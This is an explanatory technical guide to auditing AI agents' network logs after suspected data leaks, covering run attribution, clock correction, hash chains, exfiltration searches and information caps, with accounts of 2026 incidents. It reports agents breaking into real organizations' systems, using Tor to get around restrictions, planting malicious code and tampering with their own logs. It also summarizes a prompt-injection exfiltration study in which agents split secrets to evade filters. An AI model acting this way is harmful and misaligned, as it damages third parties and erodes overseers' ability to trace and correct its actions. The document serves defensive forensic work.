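Even if the records survive, the auditor still has to connect each request to a run, meaning one agent working through one task with its own transcript. A log entry can be traced to a run only if it contains an identifier that belonged to that run alone when the request was made.

| Identifier | How it leads to a run | What breaks the tie | What would have kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
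| Workload identity | The platform issued it to this run | Another program copies it | A short life, and a check that it comes from the right sandbox |
| Address | An assignment log lists which sandbox had it | Several sandboxes share it, or the platform reassigns it | The original address and port, with the start and end of each assignment |
| Credential | The issuer's records name its holder | Several runs hold it, or one agent gives it to another | A separate credential for each run |
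| Program and process number | A process log connects it to a command in the transcript | Several runs use one container | A run identifier and start time for every process |

A workload identity is a token or certificate that the platform issues to one piece of running software so other systems can check what is contacting them. If each agent run has its own identity, the proxy can verify it and write the run's identifier into every log entry. The session token that Claude Cowork's proxy requires could serve the same purpose.

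With a shared credential, such as the one for OpenAI's package mirror, investigators can trace a request only to the group of runs that held it. OpenAI listed insufficient attribution of a model's network actions among the risks its sandbox controls were meant to address, but did not remove that credential from new workloads until early July 2026. Giving every run its own credential takes little work if software issues them, and it lets responders revoke one agent's access without disconnecting the others.

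Sandboxes often share an address because many networks translate their private addresses into one public address. In the invented upload, the connection left the sandbox as 10.0.4.17, port 51544. A gateway might have changed this to 198.51.100.7, port 40112, and the code-hosting site would have received only the second pair. To trace the site's log entry back to the sandbox, an auditor needs the gateway's translation log, the public port and an accurate time, because the gateway reuses each port for other connections. If the site records only the address, the connection could have come from any sandbox behind the gateway.

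Reused containers can mislead an auditor even if every log is accurate. Suppose one agent starts a background script that waits ten minutes before uploading a file, and the platform gives the container to a second agent before the ten minutes are up. The upload then happens during the second agent's run, from that agent's address and perhaps with its credential. Only a process log would show that the script had started earlier. Using a new container for each run avoids the problem but makes each run slower to start.

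If no identifier is unique, the auditor can still narrow down which agent made a request. For example, if forty runs shared a credential and the address records rule out thirty-six of them, the report can name four candidates. A distinctive file name or search term in one transcript may then point to one of the four, but this is weaker evidence than a unique identifier because agents on the same task often do similar things.

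### Correcting the clocks

Addresses can be reassigned, so identifying an agent by its address requires knowing when the request was made. Each log's timestamps come from a machine's clock, and these clocks can differ. Time zone differences are the easiest to find because they usually shift a whole log by an exact number of hours. Errors of seconds or minutes are harder to see and can lead an auditor to attribute a request to the wrong agent.

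The upload of `customers.csv` began at 14:03:07.5 UTC and ended at 14:03:10.4 by the proxy's clock, which we assume is correct in this example. We also assume that the transcript doesn't mention the upload because a script run by the agent made it. The scheduler, which starts sandboxes and assigns their addresses, has its own clock. Its log shows that run A released 10.0.4.17 at 14:02:51.2 and run B received it at 14:02:52.9. Going by these times, run B sent the file.

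Run A's transcript continues until 14:03:30.0, almost 39 seconds after the scheduler supposedly took away its address. The auditor can check the scheduler's clock against the proxy's by using the container images that the scheduler downloads through the proxy. Both logs record the start of each download with the same request number.

| Download | Scheduler's time | Proxy's time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
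| 1 | 13:41:10.3 | 13:41:51.2 | 40.9 s |
| 2 | 13:55:02.1 | 13:55:43.2 | 41.1 s |
| 3 | 14:12:30.6 | 14:13:11.6 | 41.0 s |

The median difference is 41.0 seconds, so the scheduler's clock is slow by about that much, and the auditor adds 41.0 seconds to each time the scheduler recorded. The differences are nearly the same for downloads before and after the upload, which makes a sudden change in the clock unlikely. If the differences grew steadily, the auditor would fit a line to them instead of using one number. A clock that runs 20 parts per million fast, for example, gains about 1.7 seconds a day.

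The transcript needs a different method because it records when a command started and finished, not when the request left. A request made by a command must fall between those two times. If the transcript's clock is ahead of the proxy's by *d* seconds, then

start of command − time of request ≤ *d* ≤ end of command − time of request

with the command's times from the transcript and the request's time from the proxy. Suppose that three earlier commands in run A each contacted a site that no other run was using. They give these limits:

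| Command in the transcript | Request in the proxy log | Possible values of *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 13:58:20.0 to 13:58:26.0 | 13:58:17.5 | 2.5 to 8.5 s |
| 14:00:41.2 to 14:00:44.6 | 14:00:38.6 | 2.6 to 6.0 s |
| 14:01:30.4 to 14:01:31.3 | 14:01:27.5 | 2.9 to 3.8 s |

All three hold only if *d* is between 2.9 and 3.8 seconds. Short commands are the most useful because they narrow the range of possible values for *d* the most. The auditor should leave the upload out of the estimate, since matching it to run A's script would assume that run A made the upload, which is what the auditor is trying to determine.

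| Event | Time as logged | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|
| Run A gives up the address | 14:02:51.2 | 14:03:32.2 |
| Run B receives the address | 14:02:52.9 | 14:03:33.9 |
| The upload begins | 14:03:07.5 | 14:03:07.5 |
| Run A starts the script | 14:03:10.5 | 14:03:06.7 to 14:03:07.6 |
| The script ends | 14:03:14.6 | 14:03:10.8 to 14:03:11.7 |

After the correction, the upload comes before the change of address instead of after it. Run A kept the address for 21.8 seconds after the upload ended, far longer than the uncertainty of about 0.1 seconds in the scheduler's correction. The upload therefore came from run A's sandbox.

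The link between the upload and the script is less certain. In the logged times, the script seemed to start three seconds after the upload, which ruled out the link. The corrected times allow it, but the range for the script's start includes the start of the upload, so the times alone can't show which came first. A process log or a saved copy of the script would show whether the script made the upload. The auditor should keep the original times beside the corrected ones and describe the method so that someone else can repeat the calculation.

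### Hash-chained logs

Correcting a clock doesn't help if someone has edited the log entries. This is a practical concern with agents, since OpenAI found that some of its models had tried to tamper with their own message logs. NIST's 2025 recommendations call for constantly transferring log data to a relatively small number of log servers. An agent that takes over its sandbox then can't change entries that have already been transferred. But an intruder who gets into a log server or a dishonest administrator still can.

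A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the entry, h_(i-1) is the previous hash, and || means joining the two end to end. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0.

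If the upload is entry 500 in a log of 10,000 entries and an intruder changes its destination, anyone who recalculates the chain will get an h_500 that doesn't match the stored one. But the calculation needs no secret, so the intruder can replace every hash from h_500 to h_10000 in a fraction of a second so that they match the altered log.

The operator therefore has to store the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't change it, such as a separate company's server or storage that allows no overwriting. If the intruder recalculates the chain, its final hash won't match the stored one. The operator can also use the stored hash to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, which can't be detected from the shortened chain alone. If the operator stores the latest hash every minute, only entries made since the last copy can be changed unnoticed, and comparing the chain with the copies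 narrows an edit down to one minute of entries.

A hash chain protects the logs better than hashes an investigator records during collection, which can't reveal earlier edits. But it doesn't show that an entry was true when the logger wrote it. If a program gives the proxy a false server name, the chain preserves the false name.

An intact chain also doesn't show that the logger recorded every event. The logging software in the OpenShell sandbox, for example, can drop lines when its queue is full. If entries are chained only after they leave the queue, the remaining ones link together without a visible gap. Numbering events before they enter the queue would reveal the dropped ones, but not events the logger never saw. To look for those, an auditor needs records from another machine, such as the network gateway's flow records, and can check whether each connection in them has a matching entry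 in the proxy's log.

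## Searching a log for data that left

After securing the records and reconciling their timestamps, the investigator can search for data that left. The most reliable searches are for something specific, such as a server already linked to the incident or a password the agent could read. These should come first because their hits are fairly easy to check. Searches for unusual traffic can find leaks that nobody suspected, but most of their hits are false because agents do many unusual things for legitimate reasons.

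### Searches for something specific

The investigator first searches every available log for known indicators to find other runs that contacted the same place. A confirmed hit often yields new indicators, such as a second account that the same run used, so the investigator repeats the search until nothing new turns up.

False hits are common if the indicator is too broad. In the invented upload of `customers.csv`, a search for `uploads.codehost.example` would match every agent that saved its work to that site, while one for the project `kestrel/notes` would match far fewer. Investigators can also cause hits by opening a suspicious address from the company's network, though checking the time of each hit usually shows which ones they caused. Indicators also go out of date. Elastic, which sells detection software, points out in its analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion that the agents moved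 their control traffic between public services, so a hostname from one day may match nothing on the next.

In the second search, the investigator looks for secrets that the agent could read. The investigator collects them from the transcript and from the sandbox's files and settings, then searches for each one in URLs, decrypted request logs and any stored request bodies. Programs often encode data before sending it, so the search has to include encoded forms. Base64, a common encoding, turns every three bytes into four characters, so a secret's encoded form depends on where it starts within a group of three. The invented password `kestrel-4471` becomes `a2VzdHJlbC00NDcx` at the start of a group. If one other character comes before it, the recognizable part is `c3RyZWwtNDQ3`. The investigator therefore needs three search strings per secret for Base64 alone, and will still miss data that the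 agent compressed or encrypted first.

Most matches are legitimate logins, because an agent that uses a service has to send its token there. The investigator checks whether the secret went to the service that issued it and to the right account. The Claude Cowork case suggests also searching for keys that the operator never issued, since the attacker's key in that case wouldn't have been on a list of the company's own keys. Searching for keys works only if the log keeps the part of the request that holds them, and many logs leave it out. Running these searches on an isolated copy of the log is safer, because a shared log system may save every search term, including passwords.

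Some operators prepare for leaks by planting marker credentials (often called canary tokens), which are fake passwords or keys that no legitimate task needs. If a marker turns up in an outgoing request, something in the sandbox probably sent out the file that contained it. If someone tries to log in with it, the service that issued it can raise an alarm, even if the agent encrypted the data or sent it through a relay. If each sandbox has a different marker, the alarm also identifies the run.

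The main innocent cause of marker hits is the agent loop, which normally sends any marker the agent reads to the company that hosts the model. An agent repairing a broken login may also try a marker because it looks like a working password. An auditor can usually identify both causes from the transcript. Markers have to be in place before the incident, and they provide no evidence about an agent that never opened the file containing them.

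### Searches for unusual traffic

The investigator counts how many runs contacted each destination and starts with those that only one or two runs contacted. This can reveal an attacker's server that isn't on any list of known threats. Agents that do web research cause most of the false hits, because they visit hundreds of sites once. Package installs cause others when a library comes from an unfamiliar server. For its own product, Elastic advises filtering out repeated installs based on which program started them and what the machine is for, and treating connections to model providers as background traffic. This advice makes sense for any log.

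The investigator checks a rare destination by finding where its address first appears in the transcript. An address from a search result is less worrying than one from instructions hidden in a document. Looking for rare destinations won't find data sent to a popular site. But in a sandbox that should have no internet access, every outside destination is suspicious, however common it is elsewhere.

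The next search is for connections that sent more bytes than they received. It would find the invented upload, but also the agent's calls to its own model. If the harness sends the full transcript with every prompt, an agent with a 400 KB transcript sends at least 20 MB over its next 50 steps and receives only short replies. Finished code, test uploads and telemetry (automatic reports on how a program is running) also produce outbound traffic. The investigator can exclude the model's address, then compare the size of each remaining transfer with the files in the sandbox. A stolen password is too small for this search to find, and the investigator needs a separate calculation to put limits on the total that could have left.

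Encoded data often looks random, so the investigator also searches for long or random-looking values in domain names and URLs. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of the string made up of character i. The name `customers.csv` has an entropy of about 3.2. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that blocked values in URLs longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4.0, on the grounds that API keys typically have an entropy between 4.5 and 5.5. But a string of n characters can't have an entropy above log₂ n, so no string of 16 characters or fewer can exceed 4.0. A string that uses only 16 different characters, such as a hexadecimal number, can't exceed 4.0 at any length. Comparing a string's entropy with the highest value possible for its length and set of characters is a better test.

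That change will also produce more false hits. For example, the download addresses on files.pythonhosted.org contain long hexadecimal hashes, so every package install would match. Many sites also put random session numbers in their links. If the responses were stored, an investigator can check whether the sandbox received the value before sending it. If it did, a server probably created the value. In DNS logs, hundreds of different long names under one unfamiliar domain are more suspicious than one long name.

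The last search looks for requests at regular intervals, which can reveal a program that keeps reporting to a server or checking it for instructions. A simple measure of regularity is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Requests about every 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of one second, score about 0.02, and requests at random times score about 1. An agent's own steps are usually irregular because the model takes longer over some replies than others, so a regular pattern points to a script or background program. Telemetry is the most likely explanation, followed by programs that keep checking whether a test has finished. A process log can identify the program. If it is a script the agent wrote, the investigator should read it.

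### Why most hits are false

Suppose a log contains 2,000,000 requests, of which 50 carry stolen data. A test catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless requests. This sounds accurate, but it produces 45 true hits and about 2,000 false ones, so only about 2% of the hits are real. In general,

share of hits that are real = B × c / (B × c + G × f)

where B is the number of bad requests, c is the share of them that the test catches, G is the number of harmless requests, and f is the share of those that it wrongly flags. Here G is about 40,000 times B, so even a tiny f produces far more false hits than true ones. At five minutes per hit, checking them all would take one person about 170 hours.

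Grouping the requests by run makes the work manageable. Suppose the same log covers 5,000 runs, 5 of them bad, and a test applied to whole runs catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Testing each request | Testing each run |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Bad | 50 | 5 |
| True hits | 45 | 4.5 on average |
| False hits | about 2,000 | about 50 |
| Share of hits that are real | about 2% | about 8% |

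The run test is ten times as likely to flag a harmless run as the request test is to flag a harmless request. But its hits are nearly four times as likely to be real, because one run in 1,000 is bad, compared with one request in 40,000. The investigator also has about 54 runs to read instead of about 2,000 requests.

To wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless runs, an investigator needs a stricter rule than one hit per run. Runs in this example average 400 requests. If false hits fell at random, flagging every run with at least one hit from the request test would include about 33% of the harmless runs, or roughly 1,650. Requiring three hits would reduce that to about 0.8%. The bad runs average ten bad requests each, so the rule should still catch most of them, but it would miss a run that sent everything in one upload. False hits also tend to cluster, since one package install can trigger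 the same rule a dozen times, so it is better to count the different kinds of hit in a run than the number of flagged requests.

A second test on a different record further raises the share of flagged runs that are bad. If it also catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless runs that the first test flagged, about four bad runs and one harmless run remain, so about 80% of the remaining runs are bad. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If package installs trigger both tests, the second adds much less.

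Investigators can also mistake a true hit for a false one, as OpenAI's staff did when they traced the alert of June 27, 2026, to a test and let the test continue. An investigator who traces a hit to a task still has to check whether the task permitted that traffic before dismissing the hit.

### Testing on known leaks

The share of leaks that a search catches is hard to measure on real logs, because nobody knows how many leaks they contain. Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by causing the leaks themselves. They asked an agent to summarize a web page with hidden instructions to send a secret to a server. They ran that server, so they could count the leaks from the network traffic rather than rely on the agent's answer.

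The experiment varied where the instructions appeared (the page's title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and whether it was to send the secret whole or in four pieces. It included 30 runs of each of the 16 combinations. In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), the agent sent at least one request to the server. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user gave no sign of the leak, so a review of the agent's answers would have missed them.

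The agent contacted the server in about 99% of the runs where it was meant to send the secret whole, and in about 77% of those where it was meant to split it. Splitting the secret was less reliable for the attacker but harder to detect. The first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of the runs with whole secrets, compared with 26.3% of those with split ones. The paper also reports 15.8% for the first three requests with split secrets. By the paper's own definition, this figure can't be lower than the one for the first request alone, so the paper must contain an error.

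In the paper's example, each piece was only four characters long, which is too short to search for. In 2,000,000 URLs of 100 random characters each, drawn from a set of 64, a given four-character piece would appear about 12 times by chance. Real URLs aren't random, so common pieces would appear far more often. An investigator can instead take all the values that one run sent to one destination, join them in order, and search for the whole secret.

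In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server used to receive stolen data. Lan and colleagues report this as a false-positive rate of zero, but a search of real logs could still produce false hits. The researchers knew which server to look for, and the agent had no other reason to contact it. An investigator usually has to find that server among thousands of legitimate ones.

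The tests of filters are also hard to apply to log searches, because they don't show how many leaks a filter would catch. A filter for words such as "password" and "token" and the entropy filter each stopped every leak in 30 runs. But while the agent attempted a leak in every run without a filter, it did so in only 23.3% of runs with the word filter and in none with the entropy filter. A filter that inspects finished requests shouldn't change how often the agent tries to send them. The paper suggests that the agent avoided random-looking values while the entropy filter was active, but the agent would have had to know about the filter to do that.

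The 88.1% applies to one small model, qwen2.5:7b, under conditions that favored the attacker. The secret was already in the agent's prompt, and the system instructions contained no warning about web content. The experiment covered only HTTP requests and did not test leaks through DNS.

### Four discoveries in 2026

Searches of past runs uncovered several break-ins by AI agents in 2026, some of them months after they happened. The case that came to light fastest was at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, where an alert about network traffic prompted the search.

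| Case | When it happened | What prompted the search | Records searched | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test runs | July 25 to 28 | An alert about outgoing traffic | Network monitoring, then transcripts | Three days at most |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April onwards | OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 | Transcripts | About three months for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI's past runs | Nearly eight weeks |
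| Gemini tests | May | Unclear | Unclear | Two to three months at most |

In AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network that hides where traffic comes from. A log search for rare destinations could also find this kind of traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert led them to an agent that had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and had used Tor to avoid restrictions on GitHub. AISI then scanned the transcripts automatically, had experts review them, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

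A search of the network logs alone would probably have missed many of these actions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and a malicious code change on GitHub looks much like any other upload. Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted AISI's technical report on his blog, also lists emails under false names and five file transfers, which a search for uploads might have found. The data that left in these cases was mostly the agent's own messages and code, so searching for stolen secrets would have helped little.

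Anthropic had no such alert. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on July 23 and had found three incidents, in six runs, by the next day. In each incident, Claude broke into a real organization's systems during a hacking exercise. Irregular, an outside testing company, provided the environments for the exercises, and neither company had realized that the environments had internet access. In the most serious incident, Claude extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data.

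Bad runs were far rarer in Anthropic's records than in AISI's. With the same accuracy on both sets, the run test from the earlier example would produce about 1,410 false hits and five or six true ones for Anthropic, so about 0.4% of the hits would be real. For AISI, it would produce about one false hit and nine true ones. The test is invented, and neither organization has its error rates, but the comparison shows why a method that works on 122 runs may be impractical on 141,006.

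Anthropic could have used a much simpler test, which was to check the network logs for any successful connection to an outside address. The environments were supposed to have no internet access, so any such connection was a warning. In one run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. But those logs wouldn't have shown every theft as an upload. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package, and a security company's scanner installed it. The package sent the company's credentials from the scanner to a collection point, so they never left through the test environment.

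The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the activity. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), so the total from its July review was not final.

The Medicare case was also found in a review of past runs, but a far larger one. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, states that OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and that its security team had documented the incident by August 12. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that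 OpenAI was looking for misaligned activity, or behavior its developers hadn't intended. A search limited to stolen data might have missed the case.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. It said it had spent the month between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". According to the email, the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

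This traffic would have been hard to find with the usual searches. A statistics portal is a normal destination for research on medical spending, and nothing OpenAI described required a large upload. But Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had refused some of the agent's requests, so an investigator with decrypted proxy logs could look for places where a site refused several requests and then accepted an unusual one. The Australian government's systems also missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why.

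Refused requests also matter to a later discrepancy between accounts of the case. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister described the agent's contact with three other agencies' websites as "entirely normal". But according to Information Age's later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those agencies, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A search for only successful transfers would miss that attempt.

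There is much less public evidence on the Gemini tests. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during tests run by Irregular. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public repositories in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. It said it hadn't needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended.

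*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the systems. Logs could support this if they showed that very little data came back after each login. Without the logs, outsiders have to rely on Google's account.

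## Estimating how much data could have left

Searching the logs for known data fails if the agent encrypted the data first, but an auditor who can't read the content may still be able to put an upper limit on how much left. A request can carry information only through what its sender could choose, and most of a typical web request isn't up to the sender. If the limit is low enough, the auditor can rule out the theft of a large file without decoding the requests.

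### Free choices and fixed bytes

A sender who picks one of N possible messages conveys at most log₂ N bits, because the recipient can receive only N different messages. An agent that opens one of 1,024 pages on a site therefore conveys at most 10 bits to whoever reads the site's access log, whatever code the two agreed on beforehand. Encryption doesn't raise this limit, since it doesn't add to the number of possible messages.

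A request can be much longer than the data an agent could send with it. Suppose a search engine returns ten links of 80 characters each and the agent opens one. The request repeats 80 characters that the server supplied and includes words such as `GET` that the protocol requires. The agent only chose one link out of ten, which could carry about 3.3 bits. If the agent had written the 80 characters itself, choosing each from 64 symbols, they could carry 480 bits, or 60 bytes.

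Borders and Prakash (2009), in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic*, based a measurement on this distinction. Borders also described the method in a patent application, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (2009). It treats everything a program sends, O, as the product of two inputs:

A: U × I → O

Here I is what the program received earlier from the network, A is the rules the program follows, and U is everything else, including typed text, uploaded files, random numbers and the timing of requests. The server already has I, and anyone can look up A, so the new information in O can't exceed the information in U.

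### Measuring web requests

The method goes through one client's traffic in order. It collects the links on the page from each response, and runs the page's scripts in a simulated browser because many links are created only by scripts. For each request, it then finds the closest request it could have predicted and measures the information needed to turn that into the actual one. The size of the changes is called the edit distance.

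| Part of the request | What the method expects | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Most headers | The same value as in the client's last request | The full size once, then only changes |
| Cookie | The value that the server set | Only differences |
| URL | A link from an earlier response | 2 bits for the type of link, log₂ n bits to pick one of n links, and any differences |
| Form fields | The names and default values on the page | Up to 1 bit for a checkbox, and any text that differs from the default |
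| Time | No particular time | 6 bits if the last request was up to 3 seconds earlier, 13 bits up to about 100 seconds, more after that |

If a URL matches no known link, the method compares it with the client's earlier requests. This helps with programs that contact the same address repeatedly, such as software updaters.

The best result came from a half-hour visit to a blog. The browser sent 81,162 bytes, of which the method counted 262. Timing accounted for 118 of these, the choice of links for 86, typed text for 48, and a random number in one link for 10.

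The larger test used 507,505 requests from a month of ordinary browsing by ten volunteers. The average request was 980 bytes long, and the method counted 15.8 of those bytes. Overall, it discounted 98.5% of the bytes. Gzip, a general-purpose compression program that removes repeated text without using any information about web pages, left 132 bytes per request. An auditor without the specialized software could therefore use gzip to get a useful cap, but it would be about eight times as high.

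In one demonstration, Borders added a 100 KB leak to a day of web traffic. The leak was barely noticeable in the raw byte counts but stood out once the method removed the expected content. The method also works on disguised data. In an earlier paper, *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, Borders and Prakash criticized leak-prevention products for missing encrypted leaks.

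The 98.5% figure doesn't apply to agents. The volunteers were people using browsers, and the study left out the text of their web mail for privacy, which removed a lot of free text. The percentage might be higher for an agent that installs packages, because the registry supplies nearly every address, but it would be lower for an agent that writes hundreds of its own search queries. The method also requires readable requests and the server's responses, so it works on HTTPS traffic only if the operator decrypted it.

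### Measuring DNS queries

DNS lookups can also carry data out, so they need their own upper bound. *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) assumes an attacker who controls both a machine inside the network and the name server for some domain. The attacker can encode data in the names looked up, the order of repeated names, the type of record requested, or the timing of the queries. One query per second, timed to the millisecond, can carry about 108 KB a day through timing alone.

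The cap on how much data could have left relies on lossless compression, which shrinks a file so that the original can be recovered exactly. There are only about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ files of up to 500 bytes, so at most that many lists of queries can compress to 500 bytes or less. An attacker whose queries always compress that well can't convey more than about 500 bytes, whatever encoding they use.

The procedure groups a day's queries by client and registered domain. It replaces each distinct name with a number, so that *foo, bar, bar, foo, bar* becomes 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 plus a short dictionary. It compresses both versions with three programs and keeps the smallest size, since each is a valid upper limit. It then does the same for the record types and for the gaps between queries, rounded to 10 milliseconds, and adds the sizes for names, types and gaps.

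Compressing everything would be slow, so a cruder formula first removes domains that couldn't have received much. For the names, it is

I = C + (L × log₂ D) / 8

where I is the cap in bytes, C is the total length of the distinct names, L is the number of lookups and D is the number of distinct names. If a client looks up two ten-character names 1,000 times in all, the cap is 20 + 125 = 145 bytes, although the queries contain 10,000 bytes of names. Timing matters more here. At a precision of 10 milliseconds, 1,000 lookups can fall in enough different patterns over a day to convey about 1.8 kB.

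Paxson and colleagues checked the procedure by sending files out themselves. For a 99,438-byte file sent with an existing tunneling tool, the estimate was 11% too high, mostly because the tool adds data of its own. For a 10,000-byte file sent through repeated names, timing or record types, the estimates were 5 to 11% too high.

They then applied it to 230 billion lookups from real networks and confirmed 59 tunnels, meaning domains that received hidden communication through DNS. They didn't identify any as data theft. Staff at a US national laboratory had set up two to get free internet access on paid WiFi. The other 57 came from a feed that combined the traffic of many networks. Of these, 42 belonged to a product for evading censorship, 10 belonged to a program for free WiFi, and 5 had an unknown purpose.

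The main setting is the daily threshold above which an analyst has to check a domain. At 4 kB per client and domain, the industrial laboratory and the national laboratory in the study had about one or two new domains to check each week. Three research networks, which each supplied three to seven years of data, had 833 flagged domains in total. Two of those domains were tunnels and four were linked to malware. Lowering the threshold to 256 bytes would have increased the industrial laboratory's workload about 50-fold.

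The paper describes the procedure as free from false negatives, but this covers only leaks above the 4 kB threshold from one client to one domain in one day. A password or a key is smaller than that, and a thousand sandboxes that each sent slightly less than the threshold could together send about 4 MB a day. After an incident, an auditor has far fewer runs to examine and doesn't need a threshold. The auditor can calculate the compressed size for every run and domain, then add up the results for runs that may have worked together.

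Later research has concentrated on speed. In *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection*, Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai (2024) use a fixed amount of memory to estimate how much information each domain is receiving as the queries arrive. They argue that offline methods let a lot of data out before anyone notices. Paxson and colleagues had also tested a live version of their method, which processed a day of 70 million queries in 28 minutes. A live estimate helps an audit mainly because the operator might keep it after deleting the queries.

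### A worked cap

For example, an agent might send 10,000 GET requests to an allowed site through a decrypting proxy that logs each request in full. The headers never change, and each URL has a path of 60 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet. Each character carries at most 6 bits, so a path carries at most 360 bits, or 45 bytes, and all 10,000 paths carry at most 450 kB.

The proxy also stored the site's responses, which show that 9,600 of the paths were links the site had supplied. The free text in the other 400 paths carries at most 18 kB. The 9,600 links could also carry data, because the agent chose which ones to open and when. If it had 1,000 known links to choose from each time, each choice could carry about 10 bits.

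| Source of information | Calculation | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 400 × 45 bytes | 18 kB |
| Choice among known links | 9,600 × 10 bits | 12 kB |
| Whether each request used a link or free text | 10,000 × 1 bit | 1.25 kB |
| Timing, with gaps of up to about 100 seconds | 10,000 × 13 bits | 16.25 kB |
| Total | | 47.5 kB |

The agent could have fit a 2 kB key in just 45 of the free-text requests, or sent it through its choice of links without writing any text of its own. The log therefore doesn't rule out that the agent sent the key, and the owner should replace it.

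A 16 MB compressed archive is more than 300 times too large, so the agent can't have sent the whole archive through these requests. The first cap of 450 kB was enough to establish this. Flow records alone could not have ruled it out, because if each request took up 2,000 bytes on the network, they would show 20 MB going out, which is more than the size of the archive.

The lower cap matters for files of intermediate size. The invented customer list from the earlier example is 2 MB, but an agent can compress it before sending it. If the list shrinks to 400 kB, it fits under the first cap but not the second, so an auditor should compare the cap with the compressed size of the file. The recipient may also already have most of the data. For example, if the file is a slightly modified copy of public software, the agent needs to send only the changes.

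### What the cap assumes

The calculation is valid only if the log covers every channel the agent could have used. Headers are easy to overlook. Coder's audit log, for example, contains full URLs but not headers, and an agent can write its own headers. Without a record of them, the auditor in the worked example could account for only about 1 MB of the 20 MB sent, and the archive might have been in the rest. The auditor also needs separate caps for DNS lookups and for connections that bypassed the proxy, and adds these to the total.

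*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents. It describes an Amazon system for running agents, in which an agent can use the network only if it holds a token that permits it. An appendix sets a limit on how much outbound requests can leak. The leak can be measured by the size of any lossless encoding of the requests, provided that the encoding covers every channel. L3M limits web requests in advance because it can't undo them once they are sent. An auditor can use the same mathematics after an incident, but has to show from the surviving records that the measurement covers every channel.

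The timing figure of 13 bits per request also rests on an assumption, that an observer can distinguish 16 moments per second. Borders took that rate from earlier research on a different kind of traffic. Someone who observes the requests close to the sandbox could distinguish more. A proxy that delays each request by a random time of up to a second would remove about 5 bits per request, or 6.25 kB in the example. Reporting the timing figure separately is best, because readers who consider a timing code far-fetched can then subtract it.

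When an agent visits several sites, the auditor should discount only text that the recipient already had, because a link supplied by one site may not be known to another. Suppose an agent opens a private page on a company's file-sharing service, finds a link with an access token in it, and sends that link to an outside server. Borders's method would count only the few bits needed to pick the link from a list, but the outside server has received a working token.

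A cap also doesn't estimate how much the agent took. At 15.8 bytes per request, the cap for the volunteers' browsing is about 8 MB, even though Borders believed it contained no spyware leaks. In the worked example, an agent that had only read documentation would have the same 47.5 kB cap. The report should state that no more than 47.5 kB could have left through the logged requests, and should avoid wording such as "up to 47.5 kB was stolen".

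### When the cap is too loose

The method doesn't help with large permitted uploads, because an agent that is allowed to upload files can choose nearly every byte of them. The cap is then about the size of the upload. For the 2 MB upload of the customer list, it would be about 2 MB, which the auditor already knew from the flow record. The method also doesn't help with encrypted traffic that nobody decrypted, because the auditor can't separate the fixed bytes from the ones the agent chose.

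Some large transfers contain less new information than they appear to. In the earlier example of an agent that sent 20 MB to its model, most of the traffic was the same 400 KB transcript, sent repeatedly. If the operator kept the transcript, the auditor can count the repeated text once, which reduces the cap to 400 KB plus whatever the later steps added. Standard gzip would miss these repeats because it finds repetitions only within the last 32 KB. The auditor needs to use a compressor with a longer range or compare successive prompts directly.

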